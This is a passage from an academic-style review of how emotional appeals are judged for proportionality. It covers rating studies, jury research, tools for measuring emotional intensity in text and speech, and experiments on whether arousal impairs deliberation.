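In the most direct test, *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) collected ratings of 1,176 pairs, each containing an argument and a description of the situation. The arguments came from UK parliamentary debates on war and migration and from Wikipedia material on topics such as animal testing. In half the pairs the argument was real, and in the other half a language model had rewritten a neutral argument to appeal to some emotion, at a strength from slight to very strong. Language models had also altered half the descriptions by making an outcome more or less severe or likely, moving it nearer or further away in time or place, or swapping the source, for example replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet.

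The researchers recruited 295 people with degrees in the UK and US, and five of them rated each pair. Raters said which emotion the argument seemed meant to arouse and how strong the appeal was. They then rated separately whether the type of emotion fitted the situation, whether its strength was proportionate to the severity shown in the context, whether the appeal was socially acceptable, and how far the context supported the argument's claim. Finally, they rated how justified the appeal was overall.

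People can clearly respond to severity when the contrast is large. One argument demanded an end to animal research because of the animals' "agonizing pain, suffering and death", and raters considered it a very strong appeal to pity. The argument got the lowest possible score for proportionality when it was paired with a passage in which the animals suffer mild discomfort and briefly lose their appetite. It got the highest possible score when it was paired with a description of a test in which researchers pump a product into animals' stomachs until the animals die, which can take weeks.

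Raters gave a reason when they marked an appeal down for proportionality. Scores averaged 2.69 out of 5 when they doubted the source and 2.92 when they thought the argument misstated the severity. This makes sense if they were judging whether the emotion fit the available evidence. An anonymous tweet about a famine gives readers less reason for alarm than a United Nations report does, even though the famine is equally terrible either way.

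Across all the pairs, the ratings rose and fell together. When Chen and Eger considered all the ratings at once, social acceptability best predicted how justified an appeal seemed overall, with a coefficient of .399. The coefficients were .301 for proportionality, .165 for fit of type and .097 for support for the claim. It is hard to tell whether social acceptability matters more to people than proportionality, because the instructions told raters to judge acceptability partly by whether the emotional tone was excessive. The instructions also told raters to base the overall score on type, proportionality and acceptability, but didn't mention support for the claim, which may help to explain why it predicted so little. Chen and Eger instead suggest that this rating varied little because most contexts supported the claim.

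For appeals to guilt, proportionality was the best predictor (.502) and acceptability predicted almost nothing. For appeals to anger, acceptability (.602) was a much stronger predictor than proportionality (.137). Raters may have been judging whether the anger was decent to express, as Adam Smith's spectator often does, more than whether the facts warranted that much anger.

### Stronger appeals to the same facts

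Chen and Eger also compared 893 pairs of arguments that shared a context but differed in emotional strength. People rated the emotionally stronger argument as less justified in only 20.7 per cent of cases, which suggests that they don't generally consider strong appeals suspect in themselves.

This is good evidence against treating emotional strength as a fault, but weaker evidence about whether people notice exaggeration. The remaining 79 per cent includes ties, and many of the contexts described wars, drownings or hunger, where even a very strong appeal may not be excessive. The arguments also differed in more than strength. For example, two arguments about aid to Gaza shared a context about how many trucks a peace plan would let in. One described mothers watching their children waste away, and raters gave it 4 for strength and 2 for justification. The other called for doing whatever it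 takes to stop people starving, and got 5 for both, though many readers would find the first more vivid. Chen and Eger distributed the material at random among 59 groups of raters, so different people will usually have rated the two arguments being compared.

The proportionality scale is also better at detecting too much emotion than too little. The instructions gave mild fear about a substantial and immediate risk as an example of an appeal that should probably score high. But mild fear is too weak for such a risk if emotion should be as intense as the situation merits. A politician who played down a flood might therefore score well on this scale.

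### How far the raters agreed

Individual raters did not agree much on proportionality. Their average agreement was .289, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three raters whose answers Chen and Eger used all gave the same score 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if they had picked at random from the five options. These figures overstate how much raters agreed, because Chen and Eger kept only the three raters in each group of five who agreed best with the others on the overall score.

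Each person rated only about 20 pairs, too few to show whether some raters were consistently stricter than others. Strictness doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement, though, because raters also disagreed about which appeals were more proportionate. A measure that ignores strictness and compares only how two people ranked the pairs gave .318, barely higher than .289.

The language models GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not predict the majority's ratings well. Their predictions of proportionality correlated with the human scores at .327 and .367, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Individual raters matched each other about as closely, but the models had an easier target because a majority score is less erratic than one person's. Neither model was close to the strongest available by late 2026, so these results are little evidence of what the best models could do.

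Even better predictions would only predict how much emotion people think is merited, which may differ from how much is merited. Chen and Eger describe their labels as perceived justification, and they told raters to judge each appeal against the context alone, without checking whether it was true or complete. If a passage leaves out the best evidence that a chemical is harmless, raters may find an alarming argument about it proportionate, and they may be right given the passage even if the chemical doesn't merit alarm. They could also share a bias, as Adam Smith's spectators could. Disagreement doesn't show that there is no right answer, since people also disagree about many questions that have one.

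### Shared outrage and scattered awards

The research on outrage began with a legal problem. American juries can make a defendant pay punitive damages, a sum added to compensation as punishment. In *Punitive Damages* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and four colleagues mention two identical lawsuits against BMW that the same Alabama judge heard. One jury set punitive damages at $4 million, and the other set none.

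Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, argued that such juries mostly agree about how badly the company behaved and differ in how they turn that judgment into dollars. Their study, which Exxon funded, gave 899 people in Texas descriptions of customers whom a company's conduct had injured. One group rated how outrageous the conduct was and another rated how severely to punish it, both from 0 to 6, while a third set the damages. The first group's task was close to judging fitting intensity, because to call conduct outrageous is to say that it merits outrage.

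*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a less technical account of the study, describes how the researchers simulated juries. For each of 28 versions of the cases, they drew twelve people's answers at random and took the median as the verdict. They then drew new juries and compared the results. Verdicts on outrage correlated at .87 between juries and verdicts on punishment at .89, but dollar awards correlated at only .42.

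They attribute the difference to the scales. The scale from 0 to 6 has a labeled top and bottom, but the dollar scale has no top, and jurors have no guide to how many dollars express "very outrageous". Psychologists had found the same problem when they asked people to rate the loudness of tones without first assigning a number to one tone. Listeners chose very different numbers, and the variation shrank when the experimenter supplied a reference tone.

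Anyone who tried to say how many units of anger an offence merits would be in the same position as the jurors. The rating scale mostly hides this problem, because two people who both give an offence 4 out of 6 may have quite different amounts of outrage in mind and cannot show the difference on the scale.

### Ranking and absolute levels

Kahneman and his colleagues found a consensus, while Chen and Eger found that people barely agreed. Much of the difference comes from averaging. In one part of the Texas study, differences between the cases explained 40 per cent of the variation in individual punishment ratings, which implies a correlation of about .40 between one person's ratings and another's. Averaging twelve people's ratings cancels out many of the individual differences. Under the standard formula for averages, a correlation of .40 between individuals becomes about .89 between groups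 of twelve, which matches the result from the simulated juries. The same formula would raise the .318 between Chen and Eger's raters to roughly .85. A dozen people's combined opinion of how much outrage something merits is therefore quite a good guide to another dozen's, even though one person's opinion is a poor guide to the next person's.

Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that averaging people's ratings produces more agreement about how cases rank than about how severely to rate each one. In their study, men and women ranked the cases almost identically, with a correlation of .97 on punishment, but women rated the conduct about half a point more outrageous. The ratings don't show whether the women were too severe, the men were too lenient, or both were within the range the conduct merits.

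Absolute ratings also depend on what else the rater has seen. People who judged one case by itself tended to place it near the middle of the scale, whatever it was. This would make a trivial offence seem worse, and a terrible one less bad, than if people judged them side by side.

A panel assessing persuasive messages would therefore be more reliable at comparing how much two leaflets exaggerate a danger than at deciding whether either exaggerates it at all. But an accusation of amplification depends on whether the speaker exaggerated. The panel could place a leaflet between two agreed examples, one plainly restrained and one plainly hysterical, but someone would still have to justify the examples.

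### What happens when jurors talk

The simulated jurors never spoke to each other. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested the effect of discussion in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, recruiting 3,048 people in Arizona for 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members. Exxon also funded this study. Each jury watched a video about one of fifteen cases, such as a motorcyclist whose brakes failed or a child whose pyjamas caught fire when he played with matches. The jurors recorded their own judgments and then had half an hour to agree on a verdict. They did this once for a punishment rating from 0 to 8 and once for a sum of money. The table compares their private judgments with the verdicts and groups the cases by the size of the juries' awards.

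| Cases | Average individual rating | Average jury rating | Typical individual award | Typical jury award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the highest awards | 5.06 | 5.36 | $750,000 | $3,700,000 |
| Middle five | 4.41 | 4.81 | $380,000 | $800,000 |
| Five with the lowest awards | 1.84 | 1.54 | $25,000 | $30,000 |

On the rating scale, discussion made people harsher about serious cases and more lenient about minor ones. Psychologists call this group polarization. It may happen because people hear more arguments for the side they already favour, or because they want to hold the approved view a little more firmly than others in the group do. Discussion mostly raised the dollar awards, sometimes enormously. In about a fifth of the cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*,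 call this increase the severity shift and attribute it to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one.

Discussion hardly changed the order of the cases, but it did change how much punishment each one seemed to deserve. The experiment could not settle which level is right. Schkade and colleagues acknowledge that, without a separate theory of what the awards should be, the higher ones might be an improvement. Perhaps jurors had not grasped how bad the conduct was until someone pointed it out. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants to use the public's sense of proportion as a standard, since half an hour of conversation among six people can change it.

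### Two thresholds for anger at work

Deanna Geddes and Ronda Callister's dual-threshold model of anger at work resembles the view that a range of intensities can fit a situation. Cheshin (2020) describes the model in *The Impact of Non-normative Displays of Emotion in the Workplace*, a review of research on emotion at work. Anger crosses the expression threshold when someone shows it instead of suppressing it, and the impropriety threshold when the display goes further than others at work accept. Geddes and Callister consider anger between the two thresholds appropriate and predict that it will often do some good, for example by alerting people to an injustice.

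Dana could tell her colleague that she was annoyed to be left out, or say it rather sharply, and people in most offices would accept either. If she screamed at him, she would cross the second threshold. The model correctly treats people as tolerating many strengths of anger rather than looking for one correct amount.

However, it is only modest evidence that a range of anger fits, because the thresholds concern the anger people show rather than the anger they feel. If Dana spent a week silently furious, her anger would be out of proportion but still below the first threshold. That threshold marks where anger becomes visible, not the least anger a situation merits, and someone who hides justified anger to keep her job has not underreacted. Cheshin adds, following the psychologist Stephanie Shields, that the people with the most power usually decide which displays are normal. In an office where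 men set the rules, a woman may cross the second threshold by showing anger that the men would accept from one another.

An emotional display can also seem inappropriate even when the situation is serious. Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov (2026), in *Emotions on Our Screens*, ran six experiments on how people see strangers' emotions about climate change in news stories, text messages and social media. Participants generally thought emotional posts and quotations less appropriate and less authentic than neutral ones, though this varied by platform. Chen and Eger's raters showed no such general distrust of strong emotion. One likely reason is that they judged an appeal beside evidence for it, whereas someone who sees a stranger crying on a phone screen may wonder whether the tears are sincere. A low appropriateness rating may therefore reflect doubts about the person crying rather than about the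 seriousness of climate change.

### Deciding which emotion it is

Díaz and Reuter, in *Feeling the right way*, found that people's judgment of whether an emotion fits a situation can affect which emotion they identify. The study told 239 people about Tom, who starts trembling on his way to work, feels distressed and nervous, sweats and walks faster. In one version, an unleashed pitbull has run up to him and is following him. In the other, an old woman's little poodle, on a lead, has wagged its tail at him.

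Tom's feelings were the same in both stories, and Díaz and Reuter excluded the few participants who denied that he was distressed and nervous. Yet agreement that Tom was afraid averaged 6.68 out of 7 when the dog was a pitbull and 5.39 when it was a poodle. Only 2 of 120 people did not agree that he feared the pitbull, compared with 31 of 119 for the poodle. Díaz and Reuter conclude that people call a state fear partly because they think the situation merits fear.

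At least some of the difference has a simpler explanation. Trembling and sweating can accompany several emotions, and a dangerous dog is good evidence that Tom is trembling from fear. People who read about the poodle may have wondered whether something else was bothering him. Under either explanation, readers' opinion of the dog influenced what they thought Tom felt.

The same thing could happen when people rate a message. A reader who thinks the omission from the thanks was trivial may describe Dana's angry email as wounded vanity, while one who thinks the omission was insulting may describe the email as anger. They would seem to disagree about what the email expresses, but they would actually disagree about what the colleague did. Researchers who want to know how much emotion a text displays therefore cannot assume that human raters will separate that from how much emotion they think is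 merited.

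## Measuring emotional intensity in text and speech

Having people read every message is slow, so researchers have built tools that score the emotion a text or voice displays. The simplest tools count words, and the newest ask a language model for a rating. Nearly all of them start from human ratings of some words, texts or recordings, but they differ in how they use those ratings to score new material.

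### Counting words

Many word lists score words on three dimensions: valence (how pleasant a word's associations are), arousal (how active or calm they are), and dominance (how powerful or weak they are). *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) describes a list in which "banquet" has higher valence than "funeral", "nervous" has higher arousal than "lazy", and "fight" has higher dominance than "delicate". Arousal comes closest to displayed intensity, but a person may express deep sorrow in low-arousal words.

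The list covers about 55,000 English words and phrases. For the newest entries, Mohammad sought nine raters per term, had them score it from −3 to 3, and converted the averages to a scale from −1 to 1. To check reliability, he randomly split each term's ratings in half 1,000 times and compared the scores from the two halves. The arousal scores correlated at .98 on average, so another group of similar raters would have produced almost the same list. Raters from a different population might have scored the terms differently. About 95 per cent of the raters lived in the United States, and Mohammad (2018) had found in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance for 20,000 English Words* that demographic groups differ somewhat in how they rate words.

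To score a text, researchers usually average the scores of its words:

arousal of text = Σ (times the word appears × arousal of the word) ÷ number of words in the text

*Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) used this method to compare posts on Twitter and Weibo. For Weibo, it used a translated list that gives each Chinese word the score of its English original. This puts both languages on one scale but assumes that a word and its translation are equally stirring.

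Reliable scores for words do not guarantee good scores for texts. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) quotes older ratings in which "gun" is among the words with the highest arousal and "calm" among those with the lowest. If texts are scored word by word, a museum label about an antique gun may therefore score higher than "I can't stay calm any more".

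A more specialised approach is to count words that people use to strengthen a statement. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, do this as part of a program that scores English texts on 15 dimensions of persuasive language. Their lists grade intensity words as extreme ("catastrophic", "horrific"), strong ("absolutely", "extremely"), moderate ("significant", "substantial") or weak ("very", "quite"). The program converts the number of matches into a score between 0 and 1:

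score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

Here r is the number of matches per 100 words (strictly, per 100 tokens, which include punctuation). Two matches per 100 give a score of 0.63, four give 0.86 and eight give 0.98, so each further match adds less than the one before. A short text can get a high score from a single match. One "absolutely" in a 25-word email is four matches per 100 and gives 0.86, while the same word in a 200-word email gives 0.22.

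The program's advantage is that anyone can see which words produced a score, which also makes its mistakes easy to spot. "The damage was not catastrophic" contains the same extreme word as "the damage was catastrophic". A sober newspaper report that quotes a furious campaigner scores higher because of her words. Someone who tells Dana that being left out of the thanks was "an absolutely devastating tragedy" is probably making fun of her, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures irony and sarcasm poorly. The intensity measure also counts directives such as "must" and "should", so the clinic's flat letter telling a patient that she should book a routine check would score above zero.

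Counting also misses intense messages that use plain words. "They buried their third child on Tuesday" contains no intensifier at all.

Gong and colleagues tested their intensity lists in two ways. In the first, a person compared 20 pairs of texts, each with one high and one low emotion score, and agreed with the program's order every time. These comparisons were easy, though, and the emotion score combines the intensity lists with several other measures. In the second, the researchers divided the intensity lists into random halves and scored 1,052 arguments with each half. The two sets of scores correlated at only .20, compared with .84 for words about fear and threat, so a text's intensity score depends heavily on which intensifiers are on the list.

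### Rating whole texts

Human readers can usually understand negation, quotation and sarcasm, so a better measure might start from their ratings of whole texts. But people use rating scales inconsistently, and one rater's 3 may be another's 4. Best-worst scaling avoids this by asking raters to compare texts. They see a few at a time, usually four, and pick the one that expresses the most of a given emotion and the one that expresses the least.

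Suppose the emotion is anger and the texts are these messages about Dana's colleague:

- A: "What he did to you is unforgivable, and I'm shaking with rage."
- B: "I'm angry that he left you out."
- C: "It was a bit annoying that he left you out."
- D: "He left you out of the thanks."

A rater who looks at four items, A to D, and picks A as the angriest and D as the least angry has settled five of the six possible comparisons with two choices. A is angrier than B, C and D, and B and C are angrier than D. Only the order of B and C remains open, and other sets of four can help settle it.

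Each text's score comes from all the sets in which it appeared:

score = (times chosen as most intense − times chosen as least intense) ÷ times it appeared

If message B appears in eight sets and raters choose it as the angriest five times and the least angry once, its score is (5 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. According to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), which applied the method to tweets, researchers need about twice as many sets as texts, so each text appears about eight times. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had 3,207 words and phrases judged with both methods and found that best-worst scaling gave more reliable scores than rating scales for the same number of judgments.

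Best-worst scaling shows which texts in a collection are angrier than the others but not whether any of them is very angry, which is a drawback for studying proportion. Each judgment marks one text as the angriest and one as the least angry, so if all the texts appear equally often, their scores must average zero. A collection of death threats would therefore have the same average as a collection of polite complaints.

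Once researchers have human scores for a few thousand texts, they can train a model to predict scores for other texts. This model is called a regressor because it outputs a number rather than a category. Developers typically take a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text and adjust it until its predictions come close to the human scores. Since the model processes words in context, it can learn that "not catastrophic" is milder than "catastrophic".

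The largest recent comparison of these systems is *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, a competition organised by Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025). Speakers of 11 languages rated how strongly the writer of a short text seemed to feel each of six emotions, from 0 (none) to 3 (high intensity). Teams tried to predict the combined ratings. The table shows the correlation between predicted and human ratings for five of the languages. The baseline is RoBERTa, a smaller language model that the organisers trained.

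| Language | Best team | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | .925 | .877 |
| Amharic | .856 | .508 |
| English | .840 | .641 |
| Ukrainian | .708 | .399 |
| Algerian Arabic | .650 | .016 |

In English and Russian, software can rank short texts by displayed emotion in much the same order as people do, although Muhammad and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable for any single text. The gaps between languages are harder to interpret because the material also differed. The Algerian texts came from a translated novel and included only 901 training examples, compared with 2,679 for Russian, so the low score may have little to do with Algerian Arabic itself.

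The team that came first in ten of the 11 languages combined several large language models. A simpler option is to ask one language model for a rating, with no training. Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) tried this in *You are an expert annotator*, using GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on tweets that people had scored by best-worst scaling. When the model rated one tweet at a time, its ratings correlated with the human scores at .62 with the best of six scales and .14 with the worst. When it picked the most and least intense of four tweets, the correlation rose to .78. Part of that advantage may come from using the same method and the same sets of four tweets as the human raters.

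Newer models still have this problem. Chen and Eger had GPT-5.4-mini rate the strength of emotional appeals in 236 arguments and compared its ratings with human ones. The two rankings correlated at .69 overall but at .56 for the arguments that people had written. The others were emotional rewrites by language models, in which differences in strength tend to be more obvious. A measure that works well on these deliberate exaggerations may work less well on ordinary writing.

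### Measuring speech

A transcript leaves out much of what makes speech sound emotional. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025) uses 627 short segments of speeches from debates in the Canadian House of Commons, which one group of people rated from transcripts and another rated from video. The two groups' ratings of how positive or negative the segments were correlated at .71, but their ratings of arousal correlated at only .12. Someone who measured a political speech's intensity from its transcript would therefore learn almost nothing about how intense it seemed to people watching.

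The traditional measures of vocal arousal are pitch, loudness and rate. Software estimates pitch from how fast the vocal folds vibrate, loudness from the energy of the sound, and rate from the number of syllables per second. All three tend to rise when people are agitated. But a high pitch may be normal for the speaker, so researchers need to compare speakers with their own usual pitch. A recording's loudness also depends on where the microphone was, and some people speak slowly and quietly when they are furious.

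Newer systems learn which features of the sound matter. *iMiGUE-Speech* (2026), a study of athletes' post-match interviews, uses a system built on wav2vec 2.0, a model that had learned general patterns from large amounts of recorded speech. The system's developers trained that model further on podcast clips that listeners had rated for arousal, valence and dominance. *Unifying Listener Scoring Scales* (2025) describes a system that also uses a transcript and, during training, the identity of the listener who gave each rating. This helps because some listeners rate the same clip higher than others do.

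Researchers usually judge these systems by the concordance correlation coefficient, which ordinary correlation cannot replace. If a system rated every clip exactly two points too high, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with the human ones. The concordance coefficient is lower when the ratings differ in average or spread:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ ÷ (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the human ratings x and the predicted ratings y, μₓ and μᵧ are their averages, and σₓ and σᵧ are their standard deviations. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) explains that the coefficient measures how close the pairs of ratings come to the line on which both are equal. Suppose the correlation is perfect and the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1. If the predicted ratings have the same standard deviation but their average is one point too high, the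 coefficient is 2 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1), or about .67. If the averages match but the predicted ratings have only half the standard deviation, the coefficient is 1 ÷ 1.25, or .80.

On natural speech, good systems score in the .50s or .60s for arousal. *Lessons Learnt* (2025) reports .670 for the standard system in a 2025 competition on podcast clips. *EMO-Reasoning* (2025), which tracked arousal continuously through podcast conversations, reached .554, while an older system reached .594. In *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), five models scored between .61 and .67 on another collection of recordings. These scores are good enough for comparing large groups of recordings, but a measured difference between two clips could easily be an error.

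Systems that do well in the laboratory may also do much worse outside it. Licht tested language models that can process video, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The better models were nearly as reliable as human raters on recordings of actors saying sentences such as "Dogs are sitting by the door" with normal or strong emotion. On the Canadian debates, no model's ratings correlated more than moderately with people's. Microphones in a parliament pick up heckling, the person speaking may be facing away from the camera, and politicians rarely express only one emotion at a time.

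All but one of the models in each test also underestimated men's arousal more than women's. An analyst who relied on them could conclude that female politicians were more emotional than their male colleagues, even when human raters had scored them the same. Knowing a speaker's gender may help correct such errors. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) found that training a system to recognise gender improved its predictions, but training it to recognise individual speakers made them worse.

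### Comparing intensity with severity

These instruments all measure only the intensity of emotion a speaker displays, so an auditor checking whether that intensity is proportionate also needs to know how serious each situation is.

She could get this information by controlling the situations. She would choose one topic and write several incidents that differ in severity but in as little else as possible, much as Chen and Eger altered one feature of a context at a time. People who know the subject would rate how severe each incident is, without seeing anything the speaker wrote. The speaker, who could be a journalist or a language model, would then write about every incident with the same instructions and word limit, preferably many times. Finally, the auditor would score the displayed intensity of each text and fit a straight line:

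displayed intensity = a + b × severity

The slope, b, is how much intensity rises with each step in severity. Keeping to one topic matters because people write about some subjects more emotionally than others. If the mild incidents were about parking and the severe ones about children, the slope might reflect the change of subject rather than severity.

Suppose two local newspapers, the Courier and the Herald, cover the same four incidents involving a town's water supply. The numbers are invented, and intensity runs from 0 to 5.

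| Incident | Severity | Courier | Herald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap water is cloudy for an hour but safe | 1 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Residents have to boil water for a day, and nobody falls ill | 2 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Forty people get stomach trouble and recover | 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Contaminated water kills three people | 4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The Courier's slope is 0.1 and the Herald's is 0.9. The two papers cover the deaths with almost the same intensity, so an auditor who looked only at that incident would see no difference. But the Courier covers an hour of cloudy water almost as intensely as the deaths, so its readers could learn little from its tone about how worried to be.

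Correlation would not show this, so the auditor has to look at the slope. Both papers' scores rise in a straight line as severity increases, which means both correlate perfectly with it.

The average score measures a paper's overall intensity, which is separate from how much its intensity rises with severity. The Courier's average is 3.95 and the Herald's is 2.55. A third paper that scored 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would have the same slope as the Courier but would report three deaths with almost no emotion. It seems to understate the serious incidents, whereas the Courier seems to exaggerate the minor ones. A paper that scored 2.2, 3.1, 4.0 and 4.9 would have the same slope as the Herald but would be one point more intense about every incident.

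An instrument can show a slope that isn't in the texts or miss one that is. Words such as "killed" and "contaminated" have high arousal scores, so a word list may score an unemotional report of the deaths higher than an unemotional report of the cloudy water. To correct for this, the auditor could write an unemotional report of each incident and measure how much the scores rise with severity. Other instruments make the slope too shallow. The Persuasion Index formula levels off as intense words accumulate, and a regressor whose predictions have too little spread will score mild texts too high and strong ones too low.

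Neither the slope nor the level shows how much emotion an incident merits. A slope of 1, where each step in severity brings one more point of intensity, has no special significance because the units are arbitrary. If the auditor numbered the incidents 10, 20, 30 and 40, the Herald's slope would fall from 0.9 to 0.09 even though its coverage hadn't changed. The steps may also be unequal, since three deaths are arguably much further from forty upset stomachs than a day of boiling water is from an hour of cloudiness. A concordance coefficient between intensity and severity would not help, because it treats the two as if they were on the same scale.

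The right level has to come from judgments about the incidents. People might agree that an hour of cloudy but safe water merits at most 1.5 on the intensity scale and that three deaths merit at least 3.5. The Courier's 3.8 for the cloudy water would then be a clear exaggeration, and its 4.1 for the deaths would be acceptable. But if the Herald's editor wanted to know whether 2.1 was too calm for a story about a day of boiling water, she could learn from the audit only that the story was more intense than her one about the cloudy water and less intense than her one about the stomach trouble.

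## Whether strong arousal gets around deliberation

A newspaper that covers an hour of cloudy tap water like a disaster may frighten its readers more than the water merits, and may also make them worse at thinking about it. Arousal is how activated the body and mind are in an emotional state, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Many people suspect that enough of it bypasses deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against something.

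The hypothesis is that above some level, arousal makes people attend to fewer things, stop looking for information sooner, or feel that they must act at once, so reasons have less influence on what they decide. Below that level, emotion may help people deliberate. For example, a resident who is mildly worried about the water may think about it more carefully than one who doesn't care.

An ideal test would vary both people's arousal and the quality of the reasons they get. Suppose researchers give some people a strong case for closing a town's emergency department and others a weak one. Among calm people, 70 per cent accept the strong case and 30 per cent the weak one, and the figures are similar among slightly agitated people. If the figures for very agitated people were 55 and 50 per cent, the quality of the reasons would have lost most of its influence. Few experiments do this. Most test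 a single mechanism or whether aroused people decide differently, which they could do without deliberating any less.

### Narrowed attention

The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that strong emotion "acts consistently to reduce the range of cues that an organism uses", as *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* quotes him. He thought this helps with tasks in which most cues are irrelevant, but disrupts tasks that require a person to take in many things at once. Deliberation is often a task of the second type.

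According to *Motivation Matters*, a review of research on emotion and memory, an early experiment found that people given stress hormones responded less to things outside their central line of vision. Later studies found that aroused people remember the center of an event better and the details around it worse. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes how, for a witness to a robbery, the weapon and the hand holding it may stand out while other things fade. A resident who reads about the man who died in an ambulance might similarly remember him and forget that the larger hospital has better equipment.

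Psychologists disagree about whether arousal is what narrows attention. *Myths of trauma memory* explains that some things, such as horrific violence, may both attract attention and cause emotion, so the emotion need not be what narrows attention. Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, point out that Easterbrook attributed the narrowing to a drive to withdraw, although most people read him as attributing it to arousal. This matters for persuasion because, if gripping content narrows attention by itself, a message could distract people from relevant considerations without agitating them much.

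### Arousal left over from something else

A campaigner who opens a public meeting with sirens relies on what the psychologist Dolf Zillmann called excitation transfer. Arousal outlasts its cause, and people can mistake what remains for a reaction to the next thing they encounter.

*Misattribution of musical arousal increases sexual attraction towards opposite-sex faces in females* describes two well-known demonstrations. In one, people listened to a comedy tape, a gruesome description of a mutilation or a dull passage from a textbook. Those who heard either arousing tape liked an attractive woman more, and an unattractive one less, than those who heard the textbook. The leftover arousal seems to have strengthened whatever reaction people would have had anyway. In the other, people leaving a roller coaster gave a stranger's photograph higher ratings for attractiveness than people waiting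 to board did. This second result is weaker evidence, because the ride may simply have put people in a good mood.

Emotion can outlast its cause. In *Simulating the effect of different lighting conditions on left-turn driving behavior*, participants' anger averaged 3.25 before they watched an infuriating film clip, 6.06 afterwards and 4.09 during a simulated drive. About 30 per cent of the increase remained during the drive, though this does not show that they directed their anger at other drivers. Some findings about misattributed arousal have failed to replicate. *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* did not reproduce an earlier result in which leading people to misattribute their anxiety changed how their brains responded to mistakes.

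Even when arousal carries over, it need not impair deliberation. If the sirens make a resident angrier, she may still weigh the arguments as well as she otherwise would, unless she treats her agitation as evidence of how bad the closure is or becomes too agitated to listen.

### Hot and cold decisions

A more direct approach is to ask people the same questions when calm and when highly aroused. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, did this with sexual arousal. They recruited 35 male students in California and gave them a laptop to use in private. In the aroused condition, the men masturbated and could answer questions only while they rated their arousal at 75 or more out of 100. Twenty-four answered in both states, at least a day apart.

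The men gave noticeably different answers when they were aroused. Asked whether they could enjoy sex with someone they hated, they averaged 53 out of 100 when calm and 77 when aroused. They were also more willing to behave badly to get sex, for example by pressing on after a date had said no, and to have unsafe sex. Ariely and Loewenstein conclude that people in a calm, "cold" state underestimate how differently they will choose in a "hot" one.

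Some of these changes are compatible with good deliberation. Food appeals more to a hungry person, so she has a better reason to eat and isn't reasoning badly when she does. The answers about unsafe sex and coercion are better evidence that arousal gets around deliberation, because arousal doesn't make disease less dangerous or a refusal less binding. But nobody observed whether the men would do what they said.

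Later results are mixed. Crosby, Buss and colleagues (2021), in *Sex, sexual arousal, and sexual decision making*, showed 140 men and women a film that included six minutes of either a couple having sex or nature scenes. The sexual film did not significantly change their willingness to coerce someone or to try less common sexual activities. The differences were 0.19 and 0.06 standard deviations, and the people who saw the sexual film were slightly less willing to coerce someone. A thesis, *Love on the Brain*, tested 91 men and women and found a smaller effect of arousal than the original study did. Imhoff and Schmidt note that some earlier experiments also failed to find a clear effect.

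A threshold could explain why the film had no effect, since viewers' arousal averaged only 3.64 on a scale from 0 to 7. Among those who saw it, each additional point of arousal was associated with about 2.7 more points out of 100 on willingness to coerce. But people more inclined to coerce others may also find such films more arousing. Crosby and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no effect or that their study was too small to detect one.

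Other experiments come closer to measuring how people decide. In *A Dress Is Not a Yes*, men chose between two images of women according to an instruction, and sometimes a sexual cue pointed to the wrong answer. After becoming sexually aroused, they chose faster but made more mistakes. Practice might explain the speed but should not have caused more mistakes, so the result fits the idea that arousal cuts deliberation short.

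If urgency is part of the problem, a pause should help. *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* tested this with a competitive game in which the winner of each round chose how strong a blast to give the loser. Forced breaks made couples less negative, and when negativity was high, players who had to take a break chose slightly weaker blasts. A follow-up study found the same. The breaks may have reduced aggression by calming the players or by giving them time to think.

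### Anger and mental shortcuts

Anger matters especially because so many political appeals try to arouse it. Bodenhausen (1994), in *Negative affect and social perception*, reports three experiments comparing anger with sadness. In the first, angry people relied more on stereotypes when judging someone than sad people did, who did not differ from people in a neutral mood. In the other two, angry people's agreement with an unpopular position depended more on its advocate's credibility than sad people's did. Greenstein and Franklin (2020), in *Anger increases susceptibility to misinformation*, found that anger also made people more likely to accept false details about something they had witnessed.

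These results suggest that angry people take mental shortcuts, though trusting a credible speaker is often sensible. Sadness had no such effect, so unpleasant feeling in general cannot be the cause. Anger usually involves more arousal than sadness, which fits the hypothesis. But angry people also tend to feel more certain about what happened and who is to blame, and that certainty could discourage them from thinking further.

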